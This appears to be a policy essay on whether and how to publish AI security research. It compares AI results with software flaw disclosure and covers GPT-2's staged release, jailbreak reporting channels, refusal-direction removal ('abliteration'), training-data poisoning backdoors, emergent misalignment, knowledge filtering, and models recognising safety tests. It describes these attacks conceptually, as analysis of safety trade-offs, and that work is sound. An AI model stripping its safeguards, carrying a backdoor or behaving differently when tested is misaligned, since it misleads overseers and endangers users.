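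Better AI tools for defenders may do little, at least at first, for firms that already fail to install patches somebody else has written and tested. Automatic updates, or moving to a service that its provider maintains, would protect these firms better than another tool they have to learn to use. But many have old or custom-built systems that make both options expensive.

Unsupported systems are even harder to protect, because they will not receive a patch. In the earlier example of a flaw in a widely used device, publishing broke even once a remedy protected about 42% of devices in time. If half of all devices no longer receive updates, the patch would have to reach 84% of the others in time for publishing to break even. If 60% no longer receive updates, a patch could protect at most 40% of devices, which is too few. Owners could still disconnect their devices, but each would first have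 to learn of the danger.

A researcher who knows that many affected systems will never get a patch should count those systems before publishing details of the vulnerability. A notice telling owners to disconnect a device may help them almost as much as an explanation of how to break into it.

### Would central defenders have found it anyway?

Fast repair may be a weaker reason to publish attacks on hosted models and large platforms than it seems. As Shevlane and Dafoe noted of Facebook, a company that can repair everything at once may well find the weakness itself, so it would learn little from publication.

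These two effects pull in opposite directions in the expected-harm expression. Suppose a provider has an 80% chance of finding a jailbreak without help, and can protect every user once it knows. Publishing then adds protection only in the 20% of cases where the provider would have missed the jailbreak. For a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, defenders might have only a 10% chance of finding it without help, and a patch might reach only 30% of the targets in time. Publishing then protects an extra 27% of targets on average, slightly more than the 20% in the first case, even though the repair is much slower.

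Even the best-equipped defenders seem to miss many flaws. After the large firms in Mosk's study received Mythos Preview, the flaws found by their own teams rose from about four to 32 a month per firm, but outside reports also roughly tripled. The firms' own finds made up only about a third of the increase in disclosures, or two-fifths if flaws with no named finder count as internal. The UK AI Security Institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so providers had not found them all.

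However, outsiders usually tell a large firm about a flaw privately before it becomes public. This evidence is therefore a good reason for researchers to report flaws to the firm, but a much weaker reason to publish an attack before the firm has fixed the flaw.

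## Where the comparison with software flaws fails

In 2019, AI researchers argued about whether to release language models that could write fake news. People on both sides borrowed their reasoning from software security, where disclosure had a good record.

### The debate over GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word on the text of 8 million web pages. The company released a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse.

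OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped the delay would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. In May it adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each. It gave the biggest versions early to partners working on defences. Nobody could write a patch for GPT-2, so defenders could only use the time to study the model, build detectors and warn people.

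The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. It argued that comparisons with Photoshop were flawed because faking had become much easier and people now relied much more on social media for the truth.

In June, Rowan Zellers's team released the code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that could write news articles and detect the ones it had written. Zellers argued in The Gradient that such models were still too hard to control to do much damage, and that a serious propagandist could train a bigger one, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Zellers also borrowed the idea of *threat modelling* from computer security, where researchers study the attacks an adversary might use. On this view, defenders needed a strong generator of fake news to practise on. Even so, the team at first gave its largest model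 only to research groups that applied, and Zellers disliked having to invent the rules for access without the rest of the field.

Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, in full. The company argued in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that, as in information security research, people who want to guard against misuse need access to the tools. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, first objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 by arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they posed dangers and treated this as a reason for openness.

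*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two students who rebuilt GPT-2 had never worked on language models before and that the computing cost about $50,000. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months. Vanya Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

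The students' success in rebuilding GPT-2 is weaker evidence about attackers than it seems. They adapted Grover's published code, reused most of its settings, and thanked Google for providing computing power. Their work was easy partly because another laboratory had already published its code. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model, so withholding it could not have delayed others much longer.

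The staged release of GPT-2 produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the next smaller version had scored 6.07, so small gains in credibility could still add up to a larger one over several releases.

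When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The FBI now counts AI-assisted fraud separately, but no one can tell from its figures whether delaying the model's release prevented any harm.

### The borrowed argument, premise by premise

The argument for disclosing software flaws rests on five premises, which hold fairly well for a flaw in well-supported software such as NGINX. How well they hold for AI results varies widely from one result to another. In the table, a new capability means something like better voice cloning, which works as its makers intended.

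| Premise | Flaw in one hosted model | Weakness shared by many models | New capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will find it anyway | Often, if safeguards are weak | Often | Some well-funded attackers will |
| Knowing the attack yields a fix | Usually a partial one | A partial one, which each developer must adapt | Rarely |
| Someone owns the fix | The provider | Many developers, but nobody for downloaded copies | Nobody |
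| Publicity makes the owner act | Sometimes | Some owners act | There is no owner to press |
| The fix reaches those at risk | Yes, often within weeks | Only if every comparable model gets it | Slowly, through many separate defenders |

Fixing a shared weakness in most models may do little to protect people. Patching 80% of NGINX servers makes those servers safe, but if four out of five equally capable chatbots block a jailbreak, an attacker can use the fifth, and potential victims are hardly safer than before. The four fixes help only if the fifth chatbot is weaker, more expensive or more closely watched.

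Whether publicity makes AI companies act depends on whose attention it attracts. AI Frontiers reports that the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a channel for anyone to report such jailbreaks. People who report them may also tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. For jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic still requires researchers to join a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These weapons could do at least as much harm as cyberattacks, so outside pressure probably explains the difference.

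Without such pressure, a company may do nothing. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may make companies even less likely to act, because a record of the report could help victims prove the company's negligence.

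### A capability is not a defect

GPT-2's ability to write convincing text was the aim of the research, not an error like a web server writing past the end of its memory. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) quotes the definition used by CVE, the shared register of software flaws, in which a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A fraudster who uses a voice-cloning model does no such damage to the model, so there would be no error to report to its developer.

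Some researchers therefore prefer the broader word "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for anything that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers jailbreaks, but two companies with different policies may disagree about whether the same answer is a flaw.

The same answer can also be harmless when given to one user and dangerous when given to another. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits even though security professionals write them every day, and it expects to keep the block until it can better limit access to people it trusts. In such cases the remedy may be to check the user rather than change what the model can do, whereas the NGINX patch works no matter who sends the request.

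A model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that reports include how often a prompt produces the bad result. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a developer who tries it 50 times without changing the model has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and might wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

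### Victims who are not customers

F5's customers run NGINX, so they suffer if a flaw stays open, and they can complain to F5 and install the patch. Someone who loses money to a scam that uses a cloned voice may never have heard of the company that made the model, and the fraudster may be one of its paying customers.

The case for disclosure deadlines is weaker when an AI model harms people who don't use it. A deadline works on a software vendor because harm to its customers reduces its sales. If strangers bear the losses, only lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation can make an AI developer hurry. A notice to the model's users wouldn't reach the likely victims either.

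When a software flaw endangers outsiders, such as people whose data a website holds, the website's operator can protect them by installing a patch. No one can protect everyone who answers a telephone in this way.

### Methods that outlast a fix

Patching a flaw in NGINX makes the attack code for it useless. But if a paper publishes a method for hiding harmful requests from a classifier, attackers can use it to produce new prompts after the developer blocks the published ones. The method may also work on other companies' models or on the next version.

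An AI paper often reveals an attack method, which can help attackers long after defenders have fixed every example in the paper. Software has lasting attack methods too. Path traversal was an old idea when someone found that it worked on cohttp, and it will probably work on programs nobody has written yet. But a typical software disclosure reveals only one more place where a familiar method works.

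Deciding separately whether to publish each example can be misleading. If a paper includes ten jailbreak prompts and the provider has blocked all ten, publishing the prompts does little harm, but explaining how to generate them could still do a lot.

### Channels for reporting AI flaws

Someone who finds a weakness in many models first has to work out whom to tell. In software, CERT/CC has passed reports to affected vendors since 1988, and a CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks, and generally not to problems on its own servers. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company may therefore receive a private report that describes it differently, with no shared number to link the reports.

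Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same problem probably affects the competitors' models.

In 2025 Longpre, Appel and others proposed a remedy modelled on software practice. Researchers would send a standard flaw report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who could help with a fix, such as developers, hosting services and government agencies, and decide how long to keep it secret. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules, because terms of service that ban reverse engineering can discourage people from looking for flaws.

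Longpre and colleagues described AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" software. In June 2026 they introduced FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields that can send a report to many recipients. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff can arrange disclosure among the affected companies and issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But companies can still ignore the reports, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the form increased reporting or led to faster fixes.

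In August 2026 AI Frontiers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks come with non-disclosure agreements, which, unlike a software embargo, may never end. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company that a jailbreak also works on its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets its members share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

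There has been more progress on judging severity. Anthropic drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily attackers could get hold of it

A jailbreak's severity score can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would score zero because every scanner can already find Log4Shell.

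In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating AI jailbreaks, inspired by the one for software flaws (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A common scale would make it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak that its competitors consider critical.

None of this helps much with a new capability. A researcher with a better voice-cloning method has no vendor to report it to. A coordination centre could warn banks and telephone companies before the paper came out, but Longpre and Appel's list of recipients consists mainly of organisations that build, host or distribute AI systems.

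### Locks, viruses and bombs

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that AI researchers should also learn from other fields. The closest match for a weakness shared by many models may be the flaw in master-key locks, which also came from a feature that people wanted to keep. Matt Blaze, who had a background in computer security, published the flaw in 2003, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Each side was following the habits of its own field, since publishing a flaw makes more sense to computer security researchers, who can expect a patch, than to locksmiths, who would have to change every lock by hand.

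The comparison is less useful for judging the scale of the harm. A burglar has to obtain a key and visit the building, while someone with a working jailbreak can use it thousands of times from a desk. The building's owner can also replace the locks without waiting for anyone else, but a victim of AI fraud has no comparable fix they can make alone.

In research on dangerous viruses, as in work on new AI capabilities, a defence may not exist yet, and knowing how to cause the harm may not reveal how to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication is easier to justify when scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time. An AI researcher can similarly ask whether detectors or new banking checks could be developed in time. But a virus can spread by itself after one release, whereas most fraudsters have to deceive each victim separately. Making a virus also takes a laboratory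 and practical skill, while a released AI model can be copied in minutes. A decision to publish should therefore give more weight to the chance of a single catastrophe for a virus, and to the number of people who can use the result for most AI models.

Nuclear engineering shows why giving both sides the same knowledge can still favour attackers. If scientists had published their research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own. Similarly, a paper on voice cloning can help a fraudster deceive a bank but does little to help the bank protect itself.

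A nuclear bomb requires uranium and a large industrial plant, which gives governments something to control besides knowledge, but the best small speech models now run on a phone. Nuclear weapons can also deter an attack because the victim may retaliate, while a bank can't deter voice-cloning fraud by having its own voice-cloning model.

### The case for the software comparison

The software comparison still fits some AI problems well. A flaw that lets one user read another user's chatbot conversations is an ordinary software flaw, and researchers should treat it as one. Even for a jailbreak, the provider of a hosted model can apply a fix centrally, which F5 could not do for servers run by other people.

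Some of the differences may also disappear as the field matures. Longpre told Myers that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either. They changed after years of argument with researchers, and AI companies could change too. Anthropic's new reporting channel and the work on severity scales suggest that this change has begun.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines and that disclosure programmes are therefore unsuitable. AI Frontiers disagrees, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If these methods work reliably, a report about one jailbreak prompt would be nearly as useful to a provider as a report about a software flaw.

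These are good reasons to build better ways of reporting flaws in AI systems, but much weaker reasons to publish new capabilities, because better reporting doesn't help where there is no vendor or patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument applies best to capabilities that exploit social habits, and less well to a jailbreak that one provider can block.

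### Is software losing its advantages?

The practice of disclosing software flaws, which AI researchers borrowed in 2019, is changing. AI agents have made it more likely that attackers will find a flaw anyway, but they have also weakened the assumption that disclosure leads to a timely fix. Maintainers may have too many reports to write a fix soon, publicity doesn't give volunteers more time to work on one, and attacks may reach users before the fix does.

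The US standards agency NIST used to add details such as severity scores to CVE entries, the shared records of software flaws. In April 2026 it began to prioritize flaws that attackers were known to be using and software that matters most to the government, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). It set aside a backlog of about 29,000 entries and no longer routinely scores those outside its priorities. Severity ratings for software flaws may therefore become less consistent while AI companies are still trying to agree on their first ratings.

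Governments are trying to make up for some of this. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and helps coordinate repairs. It does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government had promised too much, but that the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first. European Union rules due to take effect in September 2026 go further by requiring manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

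Software defenders are therefore losing the time they used to have between a public notice and the first attacks, along with some of the institutions that helped them use it. But most software flaws can still be fixed completely, and supported products have someone whose job is to write the fix. The misuse of voice cloning has no complete fix and nobody whose job is to write one, so disclosing a software flaw remains easier to justify than publishing a voice-cloning paper, even under the worse conditions of 2026.

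## Safety research that also helps attackers

A researcher who finds out how a safeguard works may also learn how to disable it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *transferability*. For example, an explanation of what makes a chatbot refuse requests can help developers make its refusals more reliable, but it can also help users get around them.

### One direction for refusal

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some concepts correspond to a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that corresponds to refusing a request in each of the 13 open-weight chat models they tested. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the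 models from refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction barely affected most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it lowered their scores on a test of truthfulness.

This showed defenders that safety training can leave refusal dependent on one simple mechanism. Developers can try to build something sturdier, and governments deciding how to treat open-weight models know not to rely on refusal training. The work also helped explain an existing type of jailbreak. In one small model, a string of nonsense text got past refusals by suppressing the same direction.

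Attackers gained a simpler way, now commonly called *abliteration*, to remove refusals from any model they could download. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. They argued that this made removing refusals only marginally easier, because people already knew that further training could do it. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which such training cut refusals to about 1% in a model of the same size, for less than $200. The difference in price would not matter to a serious criminal, but the new method also removed the need for a collection of harmful answers to train on.

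Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers every method of removing safeguards, counts 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 copies compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers. The 6,000 figure probably includes copies too.

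*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of such models, found that the number of new ones was already rising in April 2023, more than a year before the 2024 paper came out. It rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. But abliterated models now outnumber those made by other methods, according to research that WYSU cites, so many people evidently found the new method more convenient.

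The number of new models rose fastest after somebody released a tool in November 2025 that automated the process. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, and the remaining 155 or so a month came from other methods or had no clear label. The published finding therefore mainly helped people who understood how models work inside for its first 17 months, until the tool made it useful to people without that knowledge.

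These figures count models and don't measure the harm they cause. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 1,643 applications built on such models, and it labeled a quarter of them explicitly malicious, but nobody checked a sample by hand. WYSU mentions legitimate uses, such as simulating terrorist attacks for police, as well as a cybercrime forum where one user recommended the tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. The models do refuse much less often. In the test that CTC at West Point describes, two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, while 57% of all responses from the 27 models tested were full refusals.

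### Defences against removing refusals

Researchers soon proposed defenses. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training that spreads the refusal over more of the answer. After abliteration, ordinary models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points, while models with this training still refused more than 90% of the time. The training slightly lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Another method suppresses the direction that abliteration removes while the model is being trained, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this method cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10% in one model with 8 billion parameters.

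Defences tend to look weaker when outsiders test them. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for safeguards in open-weight models, notes that developers often report that their defences against harmful retraining survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Outside testers found that the best survived several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that all five such defences it examined were vulnerable to abliteration. When the researchers combined one of them with a defence designed against abliteration, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time.

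Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026), in *INSEP*, made the widest comparison so far, testing seven defences against five attacks on eight models. They also measured whether the answers made sense, because a model that replies with gibberish would otherwise count as safe. Their own defence came first overall. That is encouraging, especially as earlier papers had each tried at most one attack of this kind. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and an independent test would be more convincing.

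The original finding may also have been too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions, so a defence built around a single direction might leave other kinds of refusal open to attack.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals. Its defence makes most of the model's answers to dangerous questions false once the refusals are gone. Publicity might even strengthen this defence, because an attacker who has heard of it can't trust any answer without checking it.

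It is unclear how many published defences have reached the models people download. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs. After abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. Some new models are therefore harder to strip of refusals, but the comparison cannot show whether their developers adopted a published defence. CTC at West Point argues that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly demonstrated a solution in public. Even a perfect solution would not help with models already released, since nobody can recall their weights.

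The finding clearly helped attackers more than defenders with those older models. Which side it helps more with future models depends on whether developers use the remedies.

### 250 poisoned documents

*Data poisoning* means planting documents in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The planted documents can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary testing may miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the phrase.

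Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

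Poisoning a model took about 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, whereas a 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further.

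Defenders learned that size does not protect a model, which many of them had believed. Attackers learned the same thing, and they could understand it without any technical skill. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might make attempts more likely, but gave several reasons for publishing:

- They had not shown a complete attack, because they had not tested whether a backdoor survives the safety training that follows.
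- The type of attack was already in the literature, and they released no code or data that would make it easier.
- The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.
- Defenders should not be caught unprepared by an attack they thought impossible.

The paper doesn't contain a complete attack, which is a good reason to publish it, but a temporary one, because anyone could try the missing step. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive later training is inconclusive, so an attacker who read the paper would still not know whether the attack would work after months of waiting for a new model.

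The fact that the attack was already known is a weaker reason. Attackers knew the technique but had grounds to think it impractical against large models. The new number removed those grounds, even with the code left out.

The argument about who moves first is stronger than it may seem, because a developer can tolerate false alarms. Wrongly discarding a web page loses the developer almost nothing, whereas a bank that wrongly blocks a customer's call annoys the customer. Suppose a filter catches 60% of poisoned documents. An attacker who planted 250 would be left with 100, which was too few to work in the experiments. To have 250 left, the attacker would have to plant 625, or 5,000 if the filter caught 95%. The attacker would probably not know which filter the developer used.

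But the filter has to recognise the documents. The ones in the main experiment contained gibberish, which is easy to spot, while documents that taught a subtler behaviour might look ordinary. Defenders also benefit from moving second only if they can see the training data. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect that data and would have to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

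The point about unprepared defenders is the most persuasive. A private warning could have reached the few companies that train the largest models, but not the many organisations that fine-tune models on their own data, or the academics who might find better ways to detect backdoors.

The paper did not offer a complete remedy. It found that more training on clean data slowly weakened one kind of backdoor, and suggested filtering data before training and searching trained models for hidden behaviour. It was reasonable to think that publication favoured defenders, mainly because carrying out the attack still takes access, patience and some luck.

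### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect that became known as *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others normally.

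People who might cause the problem by accident gained the most. Companies often train models further on their own data. A company that changed how a model writes code would naturally test the model's code, and it now has a reason to test the model's medical advice too. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, which might lead to an early warning.

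Attackers gained little from the finding, because anyone who has a model's weights and wants harmful answers can already remove its refusals or train it on harmful answers directly. The finding could be more useful to a saboteur who supplies training data to somebody else, since data about one narrow subject could damage the whole model. Even then, a model that misbehaves on many kinds of questions is easier to catch than one with a backdoor.

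Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules, hoping that a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no strong example. A company that notices the damage before release can still undo it easily and completely by going back to the earlier version of the model, but it has to know to check for the damage.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

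O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering documents on certain biological topics out of the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

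The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. Attackers had needed at most several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, using multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

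Learning exactly how the filter works does not help attackers much in defeating it, because the paper does not contain the missing knowledge. They would have to collect that themselves. As a rough guide to the cost, the researchers note that the harmless test questions and the documents they were based on cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who already has the information can put it in the prompt, but then has less need for the model.

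O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the collection of documents that the filter had removed. That collection would have helped attackers considerably.

They had also hoped that training a model on false information about the dangerous subjects would protect it further, but they reported no convincing benefit. Publishing this result saves other defenders from repeating the experiment and gives attackers almost no help.

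This finding, unlike the others, was a remedy from the start. It can protect only models that developers have not yet trained, and only if those developers use it.

### What makes a finding lean towards defence

The findings leave an attacker with very different amounts of work to do:

| Finding | What an attacker still needs | Who can use it for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on one direction | A downloaded model and, until late 2025, some expertise | Developers of future models |
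| A few hundred documents can poison a model | A way into somebody's training data, and a backdoor that survives later training | Anyone who trains a model |
| Narrow training can cause broad harm | Control over somebody's training data | Anyone who trains a model |
| Filtering keeps knowledge out | The missing knowledge | Developers who have not yet started training |

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model, so an explanation of how the model refuses gives an attacker most of what they need to extract it. If developers instead filter that knowledge out of the training data, there is nothing to extract. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* similarly argues that simple attacks will keep working as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

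A useful test of a safeguard is whether it would still work if every attacker had read the paper describing it. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Filtering a model's training data comes fairly close to meeting that standard, unlike training the model to refuse.

A finding also helps defenders more when it reaches them before they do something they can't undo. A developer who reads about poisoning can check the data before the next training run, but one who had already released a model's weights in 2024 could use the refusal finding only to build the next model differently.

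This test favours papers about strong safeguards over papers that expose weak ones, even though people usually learn that they need a stronger safeguard when somebody exposes a weak one. O'Brien and colleagues turned to filtering after a series of studies showed how easily attackers could undo other protections. This delayed benefit is real but hard to credit to any one paper.

### When models train on published safety tests

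Publishing a safety test can make it less useful. Developers collect training data from the web, so a later model may have been trained on the questions. It might then give memorised answers, or recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result.

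It is less clear that published tests are to blame. The poisoning experiments show that a tiny share of the training text can change a model's behaviour, so published tests could matter even though they are rare. But the poisoned documents were designed to have an effect, and a hundred of them had none. The failed experiment with false biology documents also suggests that it can be hard to change what a model has learned by adding text. And a model might recognise a test simply because the situation looks artificial.

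Testers can reduce the risk by keeping some questions private, and developers can filter known tests out of their training data. Neither measure takes many resources, so the problem is a reason to publish tests carefully but not a strong reason to keep them secret.

### Open by default, or judged like attack research?

Many researchers think safety research should be open because defenders are numerous and short of money. The work on refusals supports this view. Brugere and colleagues work at a bank, J.P. Morgan Chase, and Young works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, so a private report to the leading AI companies in 2024 would probably not have reached them. CTC at West Point says that almost nobody is funding work on removable safeguards at scale, so defenders need whatever they can get for free. Openness also exposes bad defences. Many safeguards were weaker than claimed, and outside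 testers could show this only because the inventors had published them.

The opposing view is that some safety research deserves the same scrutiny as research on attacks, because criminals can use it too. Arditi and colleagues wanted to show that safeguards were fragile, but they also presented a new jailbreak and released code. Like Souly and colleagues, they assessed the risk themselves, but researchers who want to publish are not neutral judges of whether they should. An outside reviewer might have asked what would happen once somebody automated the method.

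Reviewing all safety research this closely before publication would be wasteful. It would have made little difference for the work on emergent misalignment or data filtering, and the delay would most hurt small groups that can't afford a review. Review makes more sense when a finding shows how to disable a safeguard in models people have already downloaded, because developers can't fix those copies.

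Even for the refusal finding, the case for secrecy is not overwhelming. People could already remove refusals by other means, and other researchers were studying similar directions inside models around the same time, so someone else might well have found this one. The sharpest rise in models with their refusals removed came after the automated tool, so the argument for restraint is stronger for the tool than for the discovery behind it.

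## Which results to share, in what form and when

A researcher who finds something like the refusal direction could publish everything, keep quiet, describe the finding but withhold the code, or warn developers a few months before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the security effects of all the available options, including sharing some knowledge only with other scientists, or putting extra work into defensive tools and releasing those more freely than the rest.

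### A procedure for deciding

Applied to a single result, the factors that decide the balance lead to six steps:

1. List the groups that might misuse the result and the groups that could use it to reduce harm. "Criminals" is too broad a group if some can train a model and others can only run one.
2. Estimate how soon each group would have the result anyway, and whether it could use the published version.
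3. Find out whether a remedy exists, who would have to act, and what share of the people at risk it would reach before attacks began.
4. Compare several forms and dates of publication, including a private report.
5. Add the benefits outside security, such as useful products, faster research and letting outsiders check the laboratory's work.
6. Write down which new facts would change the decision and who will look out for them.

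The fourth step is easy to skip. Suppose a laboratory finds a way past the voice checks that several banks use. With invented numbers, in millions of dollars, it might compare these options:

| What the laboratory does | Harm added | Harm averted | Other benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private report to the banks | 1 | 6 | 0 | +5 |
| Private report, then the paper after three months | 3 | 9 | 2 | +8 |
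| Private report, then the paper and code after three months | 9 | 10 | 3 | +4 |
| Paper and code at once | 15 | 8 | 3 | −4 |

The laboratory does better to release the paper without the code, because the code adds $6 million of harm and only $2 million of benefits. Releasing both after three months is still better than doing nothing, so a laboratory that asked only whether publication would do more good than harm would release both. Even the private report adds a little harm, because someone may leak it.

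Timing matters partly because a laboratory can publish a withheld result later, but cannot take it back once attackers have copied it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that publishing a result would do $10 million of net good and a 30% chance that it would do $20 million of net harm. Publishing now is worth $1 million on average. If three months of tests would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay costs $2 million, waiting is worth $5 million on average, because the laboratory would publish only in the good case. If the tests would reveal nothing, the delay loses $2 million. A laboratory that waits should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, or what defenders will do in the meantime.

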